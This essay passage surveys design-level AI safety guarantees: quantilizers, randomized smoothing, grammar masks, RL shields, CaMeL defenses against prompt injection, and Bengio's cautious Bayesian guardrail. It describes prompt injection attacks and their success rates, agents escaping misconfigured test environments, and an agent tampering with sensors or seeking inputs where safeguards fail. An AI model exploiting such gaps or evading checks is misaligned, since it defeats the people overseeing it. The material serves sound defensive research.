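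This seems right, and it removes much of the reassurance that determinism offers. If users can't tell which prompts will cause failures, a greedy model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 is just as erratic to them as a model that fails at random once in 1,000 runs. Chien and Danks argue that a system is trustworthy if its values match the user's on the task at hand, whether or not it is random. They suggest modelling the values of users and systems to compare them, but their argument is philosophical and they do not test whether this would work in practice.

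### Where the random draw is the safeguard

The seed argument showed that, for any fixed mix of inputs, some deterministic system does at least as well as a random one. It assumes that the inputs don't depend on which system the operator picked. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random loses a third of the time, whatever the opponent does, but a player who always chooses rock loses every game against someone who has noticed. The inputs here are the opponent's three possible moves, and the random player's failure probabilities are one third each, adding up to exactly 1. Adleman's guarantee requires a sum below 1, so it doesn't apply, and no fixed move is safe against all three.

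Randomness can help in the same way against a danger that nobody has identified. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It is meant to address a weakness of systems that search for the highest-scoring plan. A score never captures everything people care about, so the plan that scores highest may exploit something the score leaves out.

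A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a source of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as those that human employees would write. It ranks the plans by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 1%, each plan in the top hundredth becomes 100 times more likely than it was in the base distribution, and every other plan becomes impossible. No plan's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q, and it follows that

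expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution) / q

for any measure of harm that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of.

Suppose that one plan in 100,000 from the base distribution is fraudulent in a way that the score doesn't reflect. With q = 1%, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a fraudulent plan, even if every fraudulent plan ranks near the top. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan could pick one every time. Raising q to 10% lowers the quantilizer's maximum risk to 1 in 10,000, but it then draws from the top tenth of plans instead of the top hundredth, so its choices are closer to ordinary plans.

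The bound depends on how rarely the base distribution produces harmful plans. If employees' plans cause serious harm once in 50 times, a quantilizer with q = 1% has no useful guarantee. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions that build on one another. Each decision can multiply the probability of a particular plan by 100, so a harmful sequence of three steps can become up to a million times more likely than in the base distribution. An operator can avoid this by applying the method once, to a complete plan, but good base distributions are harder to find for long plans.

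A deterministic system can still have the protection if its operator picks a seed at random and keeps it secret, because the bound then holds on average over the possible seeds. But the system will make the same choice each time the same decision comes up, so it will keep repeating a bad draw. Anyone who learns the seed can also arrange the options so that the system picks the one they want.

Randomized smoothing uses noise to protect a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, against tampering. An attacker can often change an image so slightly that no person would notice, and still make a classifier mistake a stop sign for something else. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a simple procedure can rule this out within a certain distance. The operator makes many copies of the image, adds independent random noise to every colour value in every copy, has the classifier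 label each one, and takes the most common label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p under that noise, then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16, where the colour values run from 0 to 1. That is enough room to change one value from nothing to full brightness, or each of the 150,528 values in a typical test image by about 0.003.

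The proof works because the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image come from two bell curves that overlap heavily. Most noisy copies of one image could also be noisy copies of the other, so the share of copies given each label can't differ much between the two images, whatever labels the underlying classifier assigns. Without noise there is no overlap, and a tiny change to the image could lead to any label.

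The operator has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee for a given image has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. The noise also reduces accuracy by making images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their method was both correct and provably stable against changes of size 0.5 for 49% of the images.

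The guarantee covers numerically small changes, which suits images better than prompts. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, and an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

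## Designs that make some outputs impossible

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees about small changes to numerical inputs. For text and actions, a guarantee that a particular output never occurs is often more useful. A system can offer this guarantee even if it chooses at random, as long as the output is outside its support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. If someone repaints the six on a die as a one, the die will never show a six, but its rolls are still random.

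Top-k and top-p sampling exclude tokens by probability rank, while other designs use an explicit rule. Engineers can apply such a rule to the tokens a model writes, the actions an agent takes, or the requests it sends to other programs.

### Masking the tokens that break a grammar

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would take the output outside an allowed set. The set usually comes from a grammar, an exact description of which strings are well formed, such as the rules of a programming language. A program runs alongside the model and repeats the same loop for every token:

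1. It looks up where the text stands in the grammar, for example "a table name must come next".
2. It finds the tokens that could still lead to a complete, valid text.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. This step is the mask.
4. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the masked tokens get exactly zero and the permitted ones share the whole.
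5. The system picks a token, and the program updates its place in the grammar.

If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token i in A is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j in A of exp(z_j / T)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a short proof that every finished output obeys the grammar. After each chosen token, the text can still be completed into a valid one, and the program permits the end token only when the text is valid, so any text that ends is valid. The proof holds for any temperature or seed, and for greedy decoding.

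Checking 50,000 candidate tokens at every step would be slow, so *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) builds an index in advance that lists the permitted tokens for each position in the grammar. For a slightly extended grammar of the programming language Python, the index took only about 50 megabytes. Speed also depends on how the grammar is written. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars describing the same strings always give the same masks, but one can require far more computation. In their example, a program that tracks every possible reading of a 1,000-symbol text needs about 167 million entries under one grammar, but only a constant amount of work per symbol under an equivalent one.

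### A database assistant that cannot delete

Suppose a shop's assistant answers questions from staff by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Its grammar permits only queries that begin with SELECT, which reads data, and it lists the shop's two tables by name. It has no DELETE statement. A member of staff asks the assistant to "clear the old orders out of my report", and the model misreads this as a request to delete them:

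| Position | Token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | DELETE | 55% | 0% |
| First word | SELECT | 40% | 100% |
| First word | Sure | 5% | 0% |
| Table name | orders | 60% | 70.6% |
| Table name | orders_2019 | 25% | 29.4% |
| Table name | order (no such table) | 15% | 0% |

With the mask, the system never starts a deletion at any sampling temperature, whereas greedy decoding without the mask would start one every time. Even if a hostile prompt raised the model's probability for DELETE to 99.99%, the mask would set it to zero. Wolf and colleagues proved that a prompt can draw out rare behaviour, but their theorem applies only to behaviour that starts with a positive probability, so it doesn't cover the masked deletion.

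The assistant can still choose the wrong table. If the right table is "orders", it reads the wrong one 29% of the time, more often than before the mask, because the two permitted names now share the probability that used to go to a table that doesn't exist. The new probability of any permitted output is its old probability divided by the permitted share of the probability at each step. Those shares are never above 100%, so masking never lowers the probability of a harmful output that the grammar allows, and may raise it.

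Listing the database's actual names also matters, because a general SQL grammar accepts any word where a column name belongs. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model under such a grammar in *Decode-Time Grammars*, all 90 of its queries named a column that the database lacked. Their system fills in the list of permitted names from the database while the model is writing, so the model cannot output invented names. By contrast, they write, prompting and further training make wrong names rarer but still possible. On their SQL test, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% with unconstrained decoding to 100% with their system, which produced about 17% less text per second.

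A perfect score on one set of queries doesn't mean that the method picks the right column in general. Zhang and colleagues say that "the model may still choose the wrong legal candidate", and that whether a query serves its purpose still depends on the model.

### Dead ends and forced answers

A mask can leave the system with no token to pick. If an operator applies top-k first and none of the 50 surviving tokens fits the grammar, every probability is zero and the formula divides by zero. The system then has to stop or relax a restriction. Zhang and colleagues' system switches to a looser grammar when the database has no suitable name. They note that this gives up the guarantee against invented names for that part of the text.

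Length limits can also cause dead ends. Commercial services cap the number of tokens, and an output that reaches the cap stops even if it is incomplete. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a mask with an extra restriction, which permits a token only if the shortest valid ending after it fits in the tokens left. On the formats tested, this restriction took effect only within the last 17 to 38 tokens. If no valid output could fit, the system could report that before writing anything. But a valid ending may not be the intended one. For example, a query for customer 1042's orders that ends after "104" is grammatical but returns customer 104's orders.

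Masking also distorts the choice between valid outputs. Alpay and Senturk give a case with two permitted texts, "a" and "ba". An unmasked model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a", it stops 10% of the time and otherwise continues into invalid text. After "b", it continues with "a" 1% of the time. It writes "a" in 6% of its drafts and "ba" in 0.4%. A system that threw away invalid drafts and tried again would therefore return "ba" about 6% of the time. A masked system returns "ba" 40% of the time, because the mask allows "b" as a first token and then forces the rest.

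The mask allows any step that can still lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. Discarding invalid drafts until one is valid avoids the distortion but takes about 16 attempts per answer in this example. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes calculating the undistorted probabilities exactly as generally impractical. It instead trains the model with the mask on and scores it on whole outputs.

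The distortion can make a system less safe. A model may begin a text that it nearly always turns into a refusal. If the grammar doesn't allow refusals, the mask blocks that ending, and the system completes a query that the model would otherwise have refused to write. A grammar for the shop's assistant should therefore include a reply such as CANNOT_ANSWER, although the model still has to choose it.

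### Effects on quality

Researchers disagree about whether masks make models worse at their tasks. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) cites several earlier findings that hard masking lowers performance on certain tasks. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with that paper, attributes most of the loss to changes in the prompt and output format that the earlier comparisons made along with adding a mask. A model that has to do all its reasoning inside a rigid data format may do worse even without a mask.

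In tests on eleven openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters, the models did as well or better with the mask than without it when the prompt and format stayed the same. One task was to join the last letters of four names. A 9-billion-parameter model got 86.8% right when it reasoned freely and a second model then extracted its answer, and 89.9% when a mask limited that answer to exactly four letters. It got 77% when it reasoned inside a data format from the start, though that score varied widely between prompts.

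Their proof explains the direction of the result. If the reasoning stays the same, a mask cannot lower the probability of any output it permits, including the correct answer. The proof doesn't cover masks that change the reasoning itself. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" helped in most cases but lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested mainly simple formats, so masks for complicated formats may have different effects.

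### Why "harmful" has no grammar

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that constrained generation "controls form but not content". This is because, in the second step of the loop, the program must decide whether an unfinished text can still end acceptably. A parser can do this for SQL because SQL has a complete set of written rules. Nobody has written such rules for harm, and they would have to account for facts that aren't in the text. For example, "Take two tablets every four hours" is sound advice for one medicine and dangerous for another.

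Nguyen and colleagues made a first attempt at masking prohibited words, in a small experiment on film reviews. Masking can guarantee that listed words never appear, but it checks only spelling. A list containing a poison's name would block a leaflet that warns people about the poison, and let through any instructions for using it that avoid the listed words. An operator could instead let a learned filter judge each unfinished text, but the filter would make mistakes, so the design could no longer guarantee that prohibited outputs are impossible.

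Masks do more for safety when the output is a request to another program. For example, a grammar can make a single refund above €50 impossible by permitting only amounts from 0 to 50. The grammar doesn't check whether a customer deserves a refund, and an agent could still pay the same customer €50 ten times. Preventing repeated refunds requires a rule that covers the combined effects of a series of actions.

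### Shields that plan ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed rules of this kind for agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A shield is a separate program that blocks any action that could break a stated rule, now or later. Engineers compute it in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the environment, without looking inside the agent.

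Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre flows out every second, and between one and two litres flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The agent looks for the settings that save the most energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at two litres a second, with nothing flowing out, would take the level from 94 to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose three litres in the three seconds the valve must stay closed.

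These limits come from treating the problem as a game. The environment makes any move the model allows, and the agent replies with an action. For the tank, this game has 602 states. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the game in those states. It interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could turn it into a violation.

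The guarantee holds whether the agent samples its actions or follows a fixed policy, and even if it is badly trained. But Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that a violation can't happen unless the environment has first departed from the model. If the inlet delivered three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The game counts every departure from the model as a win for the shield, because the guarantee doesn't cover environments that the model rules out.

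A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's unsafe choices. If it replaces choices, engineers may reward the agent as though it had chosen the replacement. The agent then never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so it may keep proposing them, and the shield must stay in place permanently. On the functional view this is harmless, but it is the situation that Arbital's non-adversarial principle is meant to prevent, in which only a barrier stops the bad plan.

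Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study random environments where risk can't be eliminated. A classical shield blocks any action with a tiny chance of later disaster, which may leave the agent almost nothing to do. A common alternative blocks only actions that raise the risk by more than a set factor. But several small increases can add up, so this alternative can't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit the designers accept.

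They also prove that no shield can both keep the risk within a limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. Suppose chance sends a robot down the left or the right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the designers accept a crash rate of up to 50%. A robot that takes only the left shortcut or only the right one crashes half the time, which is acceptable. A robot that takes the shortcut in whichever corridor it enters always crashes. When a robot is about to take the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right corridor. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it lets through the robot that always crashes, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with an acceptable robot. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep the risk within the limit and become less restrictive as they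 process records of what agents did.

All of these shields need a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates one automatically, so users never have to write it or even look at it. The paper tests the tool in small grid worlds, where the environment is a computer program that the tool can translate exactly. Engineers have no such program for an office or a website.

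### Why the model cannot guard the boundary

The text that a language model agent reads is often the hardest part of its environment to describe. The agent may process emails, web pages and documents from strangers, and some of these may contain instructions meant to mislead it, which is called prompt injection.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice by David C, its technical director for platforms research, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness in which databases ran data from a web form as commands. Programmers solved that by sending commands and data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt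 injection may never be fully preventable and calls language models "inherently confusable".

He therefore advises designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep bad text out. While a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not have access to tools the stranger may not use. He recommends training models and marking external text to make attacks harder. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword them endlessly, and against products that claim to stop the problem entirely. Operators should log failed requests to tools, which may be early signs of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

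The LessWrong commenter's "deterministic solution" makes most sense as an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to the model's requested actions, while the model itself may go on sampling. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a blog post about using language models to write software, points out that programmers have long built predictable systems from unpredictable parts, such as caches and programs whose threads run in varying order. It recommends clear specifications, tests and human review. These make errors less frequent, but only a rule that blocks an action outright can bring its probability to zero.

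### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts such rules around an agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. One language model, the planner, sees only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools.

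An interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the values against a security policy. A policy might forbid emailing anything derived from private data to anyone not allowed to read it. Text in the notes can affect the wording of the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planner wrote the program without access to the notes.

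Untrusted text can still affect which of the program's steps run. If the program archives an invoice marked as paid and otherwise sends a reminder, the contents of the invoice determine which happens. The planner can also misinterpret the user's request and write a bad program, and the policy stops that only if it covers the mistake.

AgentDojo, the usual test for such designs, has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 test cases that pair a task with planted instructions. *AgentSys*, a 2026 paper, reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL running on GPT-4o-mini, but that the agent completed only 30% of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL also used 6.1 million tokens, more than twice as many as two other rule-based designs, which scored nearly twice as high on a combined measure of security and usefulness. The paper's researchers had some reason to show CaMeL at its weakest, because they were proposing a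 rival design, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model that isn't good at writing whole programs in advance.

Small models generally struggle with CaMeL. *CapLite* (2026), a successor designed for them, ran CaMeL's original code and policies on 15 small models. On average, they completed 27% of the tasks in the runs with planted instructions and used about 94,000 tokens per run. No attack succeeded against 12 of the 15, but one of those 12 completed fewer than 10% of its tasks. An agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse, so a security score means little without the share of tasks completed.

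Most of the design's drawbacks come from planning before reading. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's reply before it has seen one, so the developers had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output format. Some tasks don't fit the design because the plan has to depend on untrusted text, such as when a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to allow in advance for many possible screens, and it wrote about three times as much text as all the quarantined models combined. Adding a second model to cross-check what was on the screen raised the cost of one evaluation from $5.40 to $11.57.

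### When several agents work together

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent divides a job into parts and passes them to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in every agent doesn't secure such a system as a whole. One agent may correctly handle text as untrusted data, then include it in a message to another agent. The second agent treats the message as its user's request, so its planner reads the text as a trusted instruction. They prove, under mild assumptions, that this weakness exists in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data.

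Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two parts, a written instruction and a set of sealed values. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and counted how often the planted instructions succeeded, with 949 cases for each model and setup:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
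|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for multi-CaMeL have more support than those for GPT-5.5 without protection. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, but multi-CaMeL also comes with an argument that planted text can't add a step to the plan, whoever wrote it. The only evidence for unprotected GPT-5.5 is the test result, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model that researchers have tested on a large scale.

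But on a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. If the trend continues, these losses will shrink as models get better at planning.

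All these runs used an empty security policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues chose this because any particular policy would have been arbitrary, and an empty one was enough to test whether planted text could change the plan. Preventing leaks through steps already in the plan, such as a summary that includes something private, requires someone to write a policy, so the results don't show how well the design prevents those leaks.

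### A rule and what its designers meant

The shop's grammar prevents the assistant from writing a DELETE statement, but the shop wanted to prevent orders from being deleted at all. Some databases let a SELECT query call a stored function that deletes rows. If the grammar permits function calls, the assistant could still delete orders with a query that follows the grammar. The shop would do better to also give the assistant's database account read-only access.

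A program can also apply a correct rule incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the masking software follows the grammar exactly, which they tested extensively but do not claim to have proved. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) found bugs in existing masking programs. The bugs it names blocked valid tokens or kept a program from ever finishing its preparation of a simple grammar. Such bugs make a system less useful but don't let forbidden output through. A bug that allowed forbidden tokens would be harder to notice because the system would seem to work normally.

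The rule may also never have been in force. In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached outside systems because someone had misconfigured the test environments meant to contain them. A sound rule against outside connections gives no protection if the software meant to enforce it is off or guards a different machine.

Faults like these are systematic failures, so voting or resampling inside the model won't remove them. They are often easier to find than a model's rare errors, because an engineer can test the rule without the model. Before release, the shop can send a DELETE statement straight to the database from the assistant's account and check that the database refuses it. It can also test a SELECT query that calls a deleting function, but only if someone has thought of that case.

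## Proofs and probability bounds for whole systems

A read-only database account stops the shop's assistant from deleting orders, but it can't stop the assistant's bad advice from harming a customer who follows it, because that harm happens outside the database. To rule out harm in general, a guarantee would have to cover what happens in the world after an output leaves the system.

### World model, specification and verifier

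*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that aim at such guarantees. Each design has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states exactly which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

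One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier has to show that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a fixed limit. The shield for the hot-water tank is a much smaller design of the same kind, with the game as its world model.

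Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It can rule out a DELETE statement but not harmful medical advice.

The AI itself doesn't have to be deterministic. Dalrymple and colleagues place no conditions on how developers build it, and the verifier can check each output before release instead of analysing the whole network. If the verifier approves only acceptable plans, every approved plan is acceptable, whether the AI chose it randomly or deterministically.

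Making the AI deterministic wouldn't remove probability from the guarantee either. A program that always recommends the same medicine for the same symptoms will still harm the few patients who have an unknown allergy to that medicine. So the guarantee has to state how likely harm is, unless the world model leaves nothing uncertain.

### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

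| Level | What the verifier does | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to templates filled in at random | How the system behaves in the tested cases |
| 4 and 5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 by also looking inside the system | That one search found no failure |
| 6 and 7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever | Little after any finite time |
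| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered | A bound after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A bound that holds if the world model does |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to follow | A bound that people can check themselves |

They argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A proof at level 9 may be far too long to read, but people can still rely on it because a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof.

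The other two parts also have scales. World models range from none, through simulators learned from data, to models that follow provably from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the verdicts of human judges, through hand-written rules for a few properties, to a complete statement of everything people might want. A level 9 proof is of little use if the specification leaves out the harm that matters.

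Since 2024, most progress has been on parts of this programme. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the tools. The machine-checked proof for Vosti, the deterministic engine, is one such part, and its specification covers only repeatable scores. Dalrymple and colleagues expected narrow successes to come first, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. No one has yet produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI agent.

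### Many theories and one cautious bound

A single world model may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping many theories of the world and blocking an action if any reasonably plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The system starts with a list of theories, each with a starting probability. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted it well and lowers the others. The system then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it.

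In this invented example, five theories started with a probability of 20% each, and α is 5%:

| Theory | Probability after the evidence | Chance that the action causes harm, if the theory is true | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | Yes |
| B | 25% | 2% | Yes |
| C | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 4% | 80% | No |
| E | 1% | 0% | No |

The cautious rule drops theory D because 4% is less than 5% of 99%. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 7.3%, so a rule that blocks actions above 10% would allow this one. The cautious rule blocks the action because it uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it kept, which is 30%.

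The theorem gives the conditions under which this figure is high enough. Let P* be the starting probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of error that the designers accept. If α is less than δ × P*, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept theory

for every action the system considers, at every moment.

Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's probability for a while, but large falls are rare. In a fair casino, a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100. By the same reasoning, the true theory has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to less than a hundredth of its starting probability. In general, its probability stays at or above δ × P*, and so above α, with probability at least 1 − δ. Any theory whose probability is above α passes the test, because the combined probability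 it is compared with can't exceed 1. The true theory is therefore kept, and the highest figure among the kept theories is at least as high as its own.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. The true theory must be on the list with a starting probability above zero, the system must calculate the probabilities exactly, and every theory must treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. The evidence doesn't have to be independent samples. If it is, a stronger result shows that one suitably chosen cautious theory is enough once sufficient evidence has arrived, but the proof gives no way to tell when that happens.

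Making the bound more likely to hold also makes it more cautious. With α at 5% and P* at 20%, δ has to be above 25%, so the example's bound holds with a probability of just under 75%. Raising that probability to 99% requires an α below 0.2%, which keeps all five theories on the list and increases the bound for the action from 30% to 80%.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by treating all the theories as equally likely and learns from each reward. It picks arms at random, but is more likely to pick those it expects to earn more reward.

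If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise a game lasts up to 25 turns. The researchers chose the explosion rule to imitate cases in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games, they compared several guardrails, which are programs that forbid an arm if its estimated chance of causing an explosion is too high.

With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked any, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average chance of harm, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions. A guardrail that used the true theory had almost no explosions if its limit was low enough.

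This is a modest result. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees something only if α is below about 0.1%. With α at 0.01%, it guarantees that the bound holds at least 90% of the time. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often in practice than the theorem required, but mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe arms. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50% chance of exploding.

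The guardrail's limit also applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, has a 93% chance of at least one.

### From the bound to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The first is to limit how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions, since a simple theory may fit all the evidence and still wrongly predict harm. The next two are computational, because the system has to estimate the theories' probabilities and then find the most cautious plausible theory every time it considers an action. A full theory of the world would also be too large to handle, so they want bounds that need only partial explanations.

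The remaining two problems could undermine the guarantee. First, designers would have to turn a written description of harm into an event with a probability. Second, a neural network would have to estimate all these quantities, and it will make errors. An agent that searches for highly rated actions might learn which actions are more likely to cause harm than the network estimates, just as the coffee robot found the plan that its penalty didn't cover.

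Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. The two agree as long as the sensors work, so no evidence can separate them, and the theorem implies that a system with a small enough α will very probably keep both. If the first theory counts interference with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them. After a successful attempt, the records would favour the second theory, which is wrong.

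Bengio has a larger plan for such a guardrail, which he calls Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals of its own. Its neural network would learn to propose theories in proportion to how well the evidence supports them, and more computing would bring its estimates closer to the correct ones. If another AI suggested an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that it would cause harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

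The bound suggests asking such a system how likely harm is under the most cautious plausible theory. Scientist AI would have no reason of its own to hide a risk, which makes it a better guard than an agent with goals. But once people connect it to an agent, the combined system acts in the world, and its safety depends on the estimates being right for exactly the actions the agent prefers.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

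The most obvious objection is that no model of the world will be accurate enough. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that guaranteed safe AI offers a different route to safety, but says that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in open and changing environments. In his example, an AI helps a pharmaceutical company improve the binding between two proteins. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding. To predict the harm, the world model would have needed to include a fact that nobody knew or that wasn't yet true.

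Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe in the model has at least a 90% chance of being safe in reality over 1,000 steps, but the guarantee falls to about 37% over 10,000. They recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model has failed, switching to a simpler backup if it has, and approving the AI only for limited periods.

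They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route. People may also be unable to read or check the AI's predictions.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. The objection applies equally to deterministic and random systems, because the missing facts are about the world.

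Großmann also objects that guarantees for separate systems don't add up to a guarantee for all of them together. One AI that helps a citizen file a comment on a planned law does nothing wrong, but a million of them could overwhelm the office that reads the comments. A specification would have to cover such combined effects, and each system's verifier would need information about what the other systems were doing.

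### The cost of checking every input

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking a capable system is too hard even with a clear specification. A policy here is a function that maps each input to one output. The central theorem states that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. A single harmful input proves that a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast general method of confirming that a policy is safe on every input. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for any coNP-complete problem.

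The proof starts from a known problem of this kind, which is to decide whether a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables is true for every combination of their values. Yao constructs a policy that does harm exactly when the formula is false. A fast safety check that worked for all policies could therefore settle every such formula quickly. Trying all the combinations takes about a billion steps for 30 variables and about 10^90 for 300.

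The argument has four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on some set of m inputs.
- Safety means no catastrophe on any input, instead of a low average rate.
- A larger error rate never lowers the risk of catastrophe.
- Society tolerates less error as systems become more powerful.

The argument depends mostly on the second, which Yao defends at length. A capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, and one failure might be irreversible, so good average behaviour gives little assurance of safety.

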